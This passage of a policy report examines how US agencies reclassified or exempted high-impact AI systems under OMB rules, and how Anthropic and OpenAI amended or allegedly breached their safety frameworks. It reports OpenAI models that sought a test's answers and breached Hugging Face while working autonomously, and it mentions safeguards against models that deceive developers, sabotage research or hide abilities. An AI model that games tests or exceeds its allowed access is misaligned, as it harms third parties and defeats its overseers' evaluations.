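Most of these answers date from around January 2026, when agencies published their inventories. The safeguards did not become compulsory until 3 April, so an agency still working on an impact assessment in January had not broken the rule. The table shows how much work remained about three months before the deadline, but not how many systems were still in use without safeguards after it.

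Veterans Affairs also accounts for most of the blanks. When OMB asked about a system's potential impacts, agencies gave no answer for 102 of the 227 deployed uses (45%), and 94 of those belonged to Veterans Affairs. After the deadline, the department answered all the safeguard questions for 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to development, according to FedScoop. If nothing else changed, that would leave blanks on the impacts question for 8 of 223 uses (4%). Much of the apparent gap was therefore missing data. But the new answers are the department's own account, and nobody outside it has confirmed that the safeguards work.

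The same problem makes it risky to compare years. Veterans Affairs had 145 of the 227 flagged uses in 2024 and left its safeguard answers blank in the first 2025 release. Those blanks may explain some of the apparent drop between Martorana's figure of more than 80% for impact assessments in 2024 and the 37 finished assessments in 2025. Among the uses that Das and colleagues matched, agencies had to answer the question on impact assessments in both years for only 26. They answered both times for 17 and left the 2025 answer blank for the other nine. That is too few to establish a government-wide trend.

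### The share that left by each route

The table compares the exits. The rows overlap and use different denominators, so the percentages cannot be added together.

| Exit | Uses that took it | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension, 2024 | 206 | 227 flagged uses, without Justice | 91% |
| Lost designation, 2024 to 2025 (Brookings) | 32 | 207 matched flagged uses | 15% |
| Lost designation, 2024 to 2025 (Das and colleagues) | 44 | 272 matched flagged uses | 16% |
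| Presumed high-impact but found not to be, 2025 | 110 | 555 uses that were high-impact or presumed so | 20% |
| Waiver, by April 2026 | 1, on a use listed as not high-impact | 445 high-impact uses | 0.2% at most |
| Pilot exemption | Unknown | 440 pilots of every kind | Unknown |
| Scope exclusion | Unknown | No public total | Unknown |

A combined estimate of reclassification is 138 of 583 uses, or 24%. It adds the 28 flagged uses that moved straight to "not high-impact" to the 110 that agencies presumed high-impact and then ruled out. The estimate overstates evasion if many of those decisions were correct, but it undercounts exits if agencies listed other presumed high-impact uses as ordinary from the start, because the file doesn't distinguish them from ordinary uses such as spam filters.

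The figures for pilots are even weaker. Agencies reported 440 pilots in 2025, but OMB did not ask which ones relied on the pilot exemption. About 218 of the 445 high-impact uses were not in full deployment, so at most that many high-impact uses could have been exempt pilots. The number must be lower, since some of the 218 were still in development or already retired.

Excluded systems could change the overall picture more than any error in the other rows. If the military and intelligence agencies ran 200 risky systems outside OMB's rules, counting them would raise the combined share from 24% to 43% (338 of 783), even if civilian agencies reclassified nothing more. The figure of 200 is invented, and the real number can't be worked out from the inventories.

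## Case reports from US agencies: reclassified systems, pilots and missed deadlines

From 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that lacked the minimum practices. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Among those that had not finished the work, only the Energy Department used a waiver, at Los Alamos. The others either avoided the requirements in other ways or missed the deadline without an exemption. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

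Agencies' statements to reporters did not always match their inventories. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory still listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, although it had retired a high-impact pilot. It listed no appeal process for its other two high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement, so on a strict reading the agency should have switched it off. FedScoop did not report any action by OMB against these agencies.

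Most of the evidence on individual systems comes from the inventories and from this one trade outlet, whose reporters compared successive inventories. These comparisons can show that an agency changed a label or deleted an answer, and roughly when, but not whether staff stopped using a tool or whether a safeguard works. Reporters also tend to pick striking cases, so the examples below are weak evidence of how often agencies reclassify systems wrongly.

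### Systems without the high-impact label

Agencies removed the label from the first five systems in this table. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) first listed the sixth in January 2026, without the label.

| System | Agency | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir tool for data on separated children | Health and Human Services (HHS) | It only extracts key details from notices and is not a principal basis for decisions |
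| Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 | Energy, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | None reported |
| Records management system | EPA | None reported |
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | None |
| Consular Consolidated Database | Homeland Security (DHS) | It is an advanced search function and not a principal basis for decisions |
| ELITE, a Palantir tool that finds addresses | ICE | It produces only address data and is not a principal basis for decisions |

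HHS classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact in 2025, and neither was among the four it had flagged the year before, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* One of those four was the Palantir tool, which processes the notices CBP must send when the government separates a child from a parent. Each notice gives the HHS office that cares for the child details about the parent, in a block of text that is sometimes incomplete. The tool extracts the key facts and checks for missing details so that staff can request them from CBP.

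HHS's reason is plausible for the first task, since a caseworker still decides what happens to the child. The second task is riskier because if the software wrongly finds that a notice includes a parent's contact details, nobody may ask CBP for them, which could make the family harder to reunite. The principal-basis test applies to decisions, so it can miss harm caused by an error that keeps staff from realizing they have a decision to make.

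Another of the four uses dealt with reports about the safety of children who had left the office's care. HHS received hundreds a day and had too few staff to read them. In 2024, it described a tool that would recommend which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking completeness. HHS may have been right to reclassify the tool if it removed the ranking function, since that made the tool safer. But if it changed only the description, the tool could still rank a report about a child in danger last. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

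HHS described both of its remaining high-impact uses as not yet deployed, so neither had to meet the April deadline. But in its entry for one, an identity check for health benefits, HHS also said that a contractor had begun using the tool in 2024.

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, found that agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Their examples of unlabeled uses include an HHS tool that flags grant applications at odds with the administration's policies and a Veterans Affairs project to assess the suicide risk of people who call its crisis line. They accept that agencies could run such systems responsibly, but think the inventories contain too little detail to tell whether they do.

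The Energy and EPA changes may have been corrections. Copilot for Microsoft 365 mainly helps people write and search documents, so the original label was probably too cautious unless staff used it for safety-critical work. But in the month of the deadline, Energy relabelled what appear to have been its only deployed high-impact uses, which left it with none to bring into compliance.

CBP's downgrade is harder to defend. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP gave no reason for it and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said, "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." CBP no longer had to answer those questions after the downgrade, and the safeguards may still be in place. But CBP still owed a justification, and DHS gave one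 for the consular database in the same update.

Whether ELITE's output is a principal basis for an officer's action can depend on how the officer checks it. The tool uses generative AI to extract addresses from arrest records and warrants. DHS says that officers review and validate the leads before deciding what to do, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Suppose the tool takes an address from an old warrant, and the person has since moved. An officer who checks other records may catch the mistake, but one who checks only the warrant will confirm the address and may send a team to a stranger's home. In the second case, the output looks very much like a principal basis for the visit.

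DHS used this kind of reclassification heavily. In January 2026 it had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had first presumed to be high-impact and then ruled out, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The uses it ruled out made up 47% of the combined group, compared with 20% across the government. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks DHS and HHS may be reading the definition opportunistically. He pointed out that HHS's published justifications are only two sentences long.

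The Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but did not list the pilot in its inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers told the agency's inspector general the pilot was not high-impact. The inspector general disagreed because the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The managers' best argument is that an investigator would presumably examine a loan before acting on the flag. The agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses, but it may still consider this pilot not high-impact.

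### Pilots and other changes of status

In January, ICE listed a tool that analyses licence plates as high-impact and in operation since September 2025. The tool helps investigators find patterns in vehicles' movements. MeriTalk reported that ICE had not completed its impact assessment or developed an appropriate fail-safe. In the July update, ICE moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation and deleted its answers about safeguards, all of which had read "in progress".

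ICE may have scaled the tool back to a real trial, for example by restricting it to a few offices. If it changed only the label, the pilot exemption should not apply. The agency does not have to publish the chief AI officer's certificate for a pilot, so the public can't tell whether the certificate exists.

A pilot can also last a long time. In September 2024, the Coast Guard began using a camera system to find people in distress in the water, and DHS still listed it as a pilot sixteen months later, in January 2026. The Coast Guard has since retired it.

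An inaccurate status in an AI inventory can have the same effect as an exemption. ICE had used a high-impact translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025, but its January 2026 inventory listed the tool as not yet deployed, so ICE did not have to answer OMB's safeguard questions. It corrected the entry in July and described the tool's risks and how it was reducing them. Bowman called the new entry a good disclosure, though it came a year after ICE began using the tool.

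The changes at Veterans Affairs look more like compliance. The department filled in the safeguard answers for 90 deployed uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other systems or returned them to development. If staff stopped using those four, the department did what the rule requires.

### Mobile Fortify and the missed deadline

ICE agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the field. The agent scans a face, fingerprints or an identity document, and the app sends the data to CBP systems that look for matches. A false match could lead agents to detain the wrong person.

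ICE began using the app on 20 May 2025, about seven weeks after M-25-21 replaced M-24-10. M-24-10's deadline had passed in December 2024, so under that memorandum ICE would have needed the safeguards, or a valid waiver or exemption, before launch. M-25-21 requires testing and an impact assessment before deployment, but it gave agencies a year to document their safeguards. ICE could argue that the year applied to new systems as well as existing ones.

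ICE had been using *Mobile Fortify* for eight months by the time of DHS's January 2026 entry on the app, yet it answered "in progress" to all eight safeguard questions, including the one on testing before deployment. It had not yet identified the app's potential impacts, which it planned to do during the impact assessment. It also said that it had not tested the underlying AI models, because CBP owns them. CBP's ownership does not excuse ICE from testing, because Vought tells agencies that lack access to a model to test it in other ways, such as by submitting queries and observing the results.

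Even with these answers, the Government Accountability Office found in February that the DHS inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. That finding concerned what DHS had reported, not whether any system was accurate or safe.

DHS posted no update by 3 April. A partial government shutdown had restricted its work for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse, because officials knew the deadline was coming. FedScoop described the app as still in use that month. ICE should have stopped using it unless the safeguards were complete, and it had not told the public that they were.

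The next public evidence is an inventory update that DHS posted in July, dated 12 June, 70 days after the deadline. The app was still in use and still classed as high-impact. ICE now reported "sufficient monitoring protocols" but, according to EconoTimes, gave no monitoring results or performance rate. The update doesn't show whether ICE completed the safeguards before April or between April and June, or whether it completed them only on paper.

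Neither FedScoop nor EconoTimes mentions a waiver for the app. Unlike a waiver, missing the deadline required no paperwork, so ICE avoided the paperwork burden (p in the earlier model), and OMB has announced no penalty (F). The DHS waiver power that Wilkinson described dates only from September and does not cover OMB's requirements.

*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that DHS and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. DHS had disclosure problems before the April deadline. According to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), the department's inspector general found in February 2025 that it had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system.

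### Systems that agencies stopped or upgraded

The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet federal standards. This is the clearest claim of success, but it is hard to check because Labor did not name the systems to FedScoop and its previous inventory had no risk levels. The new inventory has one high-impact use, which removes personal information from records.

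Reclassification can also bring a system under the rule. In its July update, DHS reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards. Bowman said this showed the process can work. But DHS said an appeal process was "not applicable", and Bowman objected that the tool could contribute to someone being detained or prevented from travelling.

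ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", a high-impact tool it had used since February 2019. The tool rated people awaiting immigration proceedings outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to disappear. ICE gave no reason, but Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the tool had not helped the agency as intended. The deadline may have contributed, since ICE would have had to complete the safeguards to keep the tool, but the timing alone does not show that.

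ICE also retired a high-impact tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés. It had launched the tool in January 2026, before finishing the testing and impact assessment. A month after DHS disclosed that ICE had retired the tool, other agencies received advice that could let them use similar tools without those safeguards.

### OPM's advice on hiring

On 27 August, Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not high-impact. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that agencies had been "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. Hiring a federal employee takes 87 days on average, and the administration wants to reduce this to 80.

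M-25-21 presumes that AI used for hiring or pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for decisions. Kupor argues that AI is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result.

This seems to conflict with M-25-21, under which a system can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Kupor agrees that oversight alone does not exempt a system. In OPM's view, a system's status depends on whether the official's own review and evaluation "supply the decision's own justification", and a signature on the AI's recommendation is not enough.

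The table summarises how Kupor applies the test.

| Use of AI | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting job announcements | An official reviews, revises and adopts the draft | An official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
| Screening résumés | An official checks the whole application and bases the decision on it | Officials approve the AI's output without checking the application |
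| Recommending whom to reject or refer | The official cites evidence from the application and records an independent conclusion | The official only restates the AI's reasons |
| Scoring and ranking applicants | An official can trace each score to the scoring plan and the applicant's answers | Nobody can trace the score or review how the AI reached it |
| Checking files before a job offer | The AI finds missing paperwork and an official verifies any serious problem | The output affects the applicant's rating, ranking or performance-based eligibility |

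Kupor's reading is consistent with M-25-21's footnote on principal basis, and it requires more proof than many agencies have given. He asks for facts about what the official does with a tool's output, whereas HHS and ICE described what their tools produce. The sentence that Justice copied for 32 systems would also fail this test. Kupor provides a form for documenting each reclassification, but his advice is not binding, and M-25-21 prevails if the two conflict.

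Anex-Ries welcomed the memo's clearer instructions but called its advice on evaluating applicants the "most striking example" of a worrying approach (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). He argued that an AI's summary or recommendation will probably strongly influence who gets the job, even if an official makes the final decision.

The time that independent review takes strengthens this objection. Suppose an official has 300 applications and needs 20 minutes to read each one, or 100 hours in total. Reading an AI summary of each takes three minutes, or 15 hours in total. If the official reads both, the work takes 115 hours and the AI has saved no reading time. It might still improve accuracy or help with the paperwork. But an agency that wants faster decisions has a strong reason to let officials rely on the summaries, and that would make the tool high-impact under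 Kupor's own test.

Kupor's conditions partly allow for such reliance. For résumé screening, agencies must check the AI's accuracy on enough samples "to support the official's reliance", with particular attention to cases in which an applicant would be rejected. Sampling is a sensible safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the official would reach the same result independently. It also resembles the testing the agency would have to do if it accepted the high-impact label.

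Staff shortages make a superficial review more likely. The federal government lost thousands of workers in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, said in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT work, not hiring, and wanted strict limits on what AI agents could access. But a hiring office with the same shortage would struggle to read every application in full.

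OPM could check whether officials actually review the AI's recommendations. It plans to cover AI in its oversight of agencies' hiring, and Kupor wants each file to record the official's own conclusion when AI recommends whom to reject or refer. An auditor could then count how often officials disagree with the AI. If they never disagree in several hundred cases, the auditor could read a sample of the applications to see whether the AI was right every time or the officials had stopped checking.

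## Case reports from AI companies: amended commitments and alleged breaches

An AI company can avoid keeping its own safety promise in three ways that critics and reporters often confuse. Suppose a company has promised that outsiders will test every new model before launch, but it launches one without the test. If its policy allows this once a rival has released a similar model, and a rival has, the company is using an exception. If it deleted the promise before the launch, it amended its policy. If the promise still stood and no exception applied, it breached the policy. In all three cases the public gets a model that outsiders haven't tested, but only a breach can violate the company's framework under California's SB 53.

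The cases below involve Anthropic and OpenAI. The Anthropic cases are mostly amendments to its policy, while the OpenAI cases are disputes about what its policy means. Anthropic's changes are easy to trace because it publishes each version with a log of changes. A company that changed its practice quietly would leave fewer cases to find, so the number of cases doesn't show which company is less reliable.

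### The lapses that Anthropic reported

In October 2024, a year after adopting its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic listed four instances in which it had not met "the full letter" of the policy:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
- It replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without amending the policy, which the text arguably required.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step.
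- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the policy's sixfold buffer, a margin for further growth in a model's abilities.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. That judgment is easy to accept for a three-day delay. The weak testing techniques matter more, because a tester who doesn't get a model's best performance may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

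Anthropic responded to the weak techniques by tracking such gaps. In the other three cases it changed the policy. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had made teams rush. It replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates, saying nobody could yet predict such margins precisely. It also clarified the wording on replacement tests. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic disclosed the lapses together with the new policy, so outsiders had no chance to argue first that it should keep the old rules and comply with them.

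Anthropic's public log lists no further lapses up to May 2026. The company may have had none, but it has also weakened its promise to report them. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would "periodically release information" on internal reports of possible noncompliance. In the governance section of the current policy, it promises the board quarterly updates on such reports but says only that it "may" tell the public when it confirms one that involves a material safety risk.

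### The insider footnote of May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

In the version that took effect in March, Anthropic promised to reduce "most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The May version covers only "basic" insider risk, which means risk from people with no access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes everyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

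Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 150 of whom have or can request such access, and two of those 150 secretly work for a foreign government. The March wording would have excluded roughly those two, while the May wording excludes all 150, the people best placed to steal the model.

Anthropic called this "a minor revision". It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that they were more likely to get such a model through a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. The few employees able to steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. For models that could automate research, the concern was sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require theft.

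The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable. The argument about numbers is weaker, because one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could give everyone an unguarded model.

Then as now, the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so this was an amendment, not a breach. If Anthropic's controls already met the March wording, the amendment did little to reduce protection at the time. If they didn't, it spared the company from finding interim measures, delaying the model or breaking its promise.

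Anthropic had dropped another commitment a few weeks earlier. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level's capability thresholds, and the warning tests for them, before it trained ASL-3 models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the later policy had high-level thresholds but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic did not mention the decision in its log entry for the larger rewrite of October 2024. It first mentioned it there in the March 2025 entry, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels.

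Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic has "a defined process" for updates, which involves the board and the trust. This answers the charge that Anthropic can change the policy on a whim, but not the concern about public scrutiny, because the public has no say in the process.

### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

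Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show it had the required safeguards. It would pause training any model at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. In the worst case, it would withdraw a model from use or delete its weights.

Anthropic's promise always included an exception. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer, whether or not it was considered a bad actor, that had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including its own contribution, and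 to press the US government for regulation.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Previously, its default was strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will add the stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. GovAI stresses that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the change weakened what it had promised for more capable models.

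Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the rewrite, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME report. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about whether one company could slow down without government involvement.

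Anthropic published a fuller explanation on the day of the change. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic added that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a company might be unable to meet the highest security standards alone.

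GovAI describes three choices Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would prevent it from doing safety research on the best models. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its own models. Or it could drop the promise and say why, which GovAI prefers.

But GovAI thinks the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas Anthropic will attract less if it admits high risk in a report and justifies the release there. Many people had believed the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

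The release pause that Eadicicco reported nine months later shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. The promise would have mattered most if Anthropic had wanted to go ahead with the release.

### A threshold that Anthropic redefined three times

Anthropic also changed how it decides whether AI has begun to automate AI research. Until February 2026, it used two thresholds. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It reached the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could help compress about two years of AI progress into one. If a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to develop a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own.

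On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Its policy at the time required it to treat a threshold as crossed unless it could make the required case that the model was safely below it. Anthropic had followed that principle in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards without proof that its model could help make weapons. This time it judged the model to be below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. The report probably covered much of what the policy would have required.

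Two weeks later, the rewrite removed the lower threshold. Anthropic has since amended the remaining one twice. In April it clarified that AI must double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. Under the wording it adopted in July, the threshold is not met if a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools kept it unchanged, even though AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it.

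Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration, and a steady pace is not a sign of one. This is coherent, although both amendments ruled out ways a model could have met the threshold. Anthropic was open about the amendments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on policy changes since the previous report, including the updated threshold.

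Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently" meet the threshold before it declared in November that it had, according to Zinner. It would probably not have volunteered this if it had redefined the threshold only to avoid reaching it. But reaching the threshold now requires much less of Anthropic. Under the old policy, as GovAI points out, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The rewritten policy made it easier for Anthropic to be candid about its models, partly because it reduced those obligations.

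### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. In its safety report, OpenAI said this was the first launch it had treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, calling it the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026).

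Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework and therefore SB 53. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case a model deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release (Fortune, 2026).

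OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, and did not claim to have used an exception. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report. In OpenAI's view, a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated that ability.

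OpenAI may have originally intended the narrower reading, but it published the clarification with the release, when it already needed that reading. Its defence is also weakened because it applied different standards of proof to the two conditions. It assumed high cybersecurity risk without definitive evidence, but did not assume long-range autonomy because the model had not demonstrated it. In the same safety report, OpenAI promoted the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". This ability is not necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, but it is close enough that a precautionary approach might have covered both.

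A company has an advantage when it interprets its own policy. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but nobody applies that principle to a voluntary safety policy. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic left unintended ambiguities to the judgment of its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer and said it would aim to clarify them in the next version.

SB 53 could in principle change this, because a court might have to decide what a framework requires. But Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute five months later in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* and reported no ruling or penalty.

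### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's highest risk level

Nolan was writing about the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, in which two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models reportedly worked independently for days, which weakened OpenAI's earlier defence.

| | GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Models in the July breach |
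|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk | Yes, as a precaution | Yes, at least for GPT-5.6 |
| Long-range autonomy | Not demonstrated, according to OpenAI | Apparently |
| Extra safeguards due on the Midas Project's reading | Yes | Yes |
| Extra safeguards due on OpenAI's reading | No | Apparently yes |

Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI may have had safeguards that failed, but it did not answer Nolan's specific questions about its risk policy.

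Several safety experts made the more serious allegation that the models had reached "critical", the top risk level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches the level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

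A single breach is little evidence about "many" systems, so the critics have a better case on the new kind of attack. Johnson thinks a plain reading supports them, because the models tried different lines of attack over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he also pointed out that OpenAI has a possible defence, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

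Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed the critical rating and whether it would have the safeguards for that rating in place before going further. He said OpenAI must *implement* them before development can continue. The sentence Nolan quotes from the framework is weaker. It requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards, so on that wording OpenAI could end the halt by writing an adequate plan.

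OpenAI called the incident unprecedented. It promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and then a technical report. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, said that if this incident did not count as critical, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold works. The request is fair even if OpenAI rated the incident correctly, because outsiders cannot rely on a threshold if they can't tell when a model has crossed it.

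### No public use of a competitor clause

In none of these cases did a company publicly invoke a competitor clause. The table sorts them by what the company did.

| Case | Type | Who decided | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's late and incomplete tests | Breaches, which Anthropic reported | Not stated | October 2024, with the new policy |
| Anthropic's dropped warning tests | Amendment | Board, after consulting the trust | Log entry of March 2025 |
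| Anthropic's insider footnote | Amendment | Board, after consulting the trust | By 14 May 2025 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Amendment | Chief executive and board | 24 February 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Disputed reading, alleged breach | Not stated | In the safety report at release |
| OpenAI's "critical" level | Alleged breach, unresolved | Not stated | July 2026, after the incident |

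Anthropic came closest to invoking its competitor clause in February 2026, when it used the argument behind the clause to justify rewriting the whole policy. In the July version, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen", which suggests that it had not needed the clause.

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025 and must announce any use of it. In the two 2026 disputes, OpenAI publicly defended itself by arguing about the wording in February and pointing to a pending review in July. It did not base either defence on competitors' actions.

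Companies have good reason to avoid using competitor clauses. To use its old clause, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and lobby for regulation, whereas an amendment required only the board's approval and an entry in the log. US agencies seem to make a similar choice when they reclassify systems instead of filing waivers. The number of times companies use competitor clauses would therefore be a poor measure of how much competition weakens safety policies.

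### Learning or retreat

Anthropic's general defence is that it wrote its first policy before anyone had tried to run one, always meant to revise it, and learned from practice that it needed more flexibility. GovAI agrees that today's policies will not remain adequate as capabilities grow, and thinks companies should keep revising them. Zvi is more critical, writing in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

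Both views have some support in the log. Several amendments made the policy stricter. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and in April 2026 it gave the trust power over the choice of outside reviewers. Anthropic also says the original policy pushed staff to develop the filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

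Anthropic narrowed the insider rule just before it had to apply the standard. This timing doesn't reliably show whether the company was learning or retreating, because honest corrections would often come at the same point, when companies first try to apply a rule and discover its faults.

A more useful check is whether the company's reason for a change would still hold if compliance cost nothing. In the earlier model's terms, a company has learned something if it finds that a safeguard prevents less harm than it thought or that another works better, but it is retreating if the expected harm, H, is the same and the cost of compliance, c, has become too high. Anthropic's longer test interval passes, because rushed tests are worse even if they are free. The insider footnote would pass if Anthropic were right that theft by employees adds little risk, but that is doubtful. Dropping the promise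 to pause fails the check and was a retreat, because Anthropic's main reason was what it would lose to rivals. The decision may still have been right, as the example of Ash and Birch showed.

A company that finds a rule too burdensome can change it and claim to have learned something new about the risk, so someone else needs to check. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether it followed its main procedures, not whether the results were safe. A reviewer could also report whether the company met the old wording on the day it changed a rule. For the insider footnote, that would have shown whether the company was correcting a rule it already met or avoiding one it could not meet.

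It also matters whether a company replaces the commitments it removes. Anthropic replaced some of its binding commitments with public goals that it grades itself. One was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. Meeting a specific, measurable goal is better evidence of progress than a general promise to improve. But Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and declared success, and failure would not have required it to delay a model.

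## Studies of self-exemption under other rules

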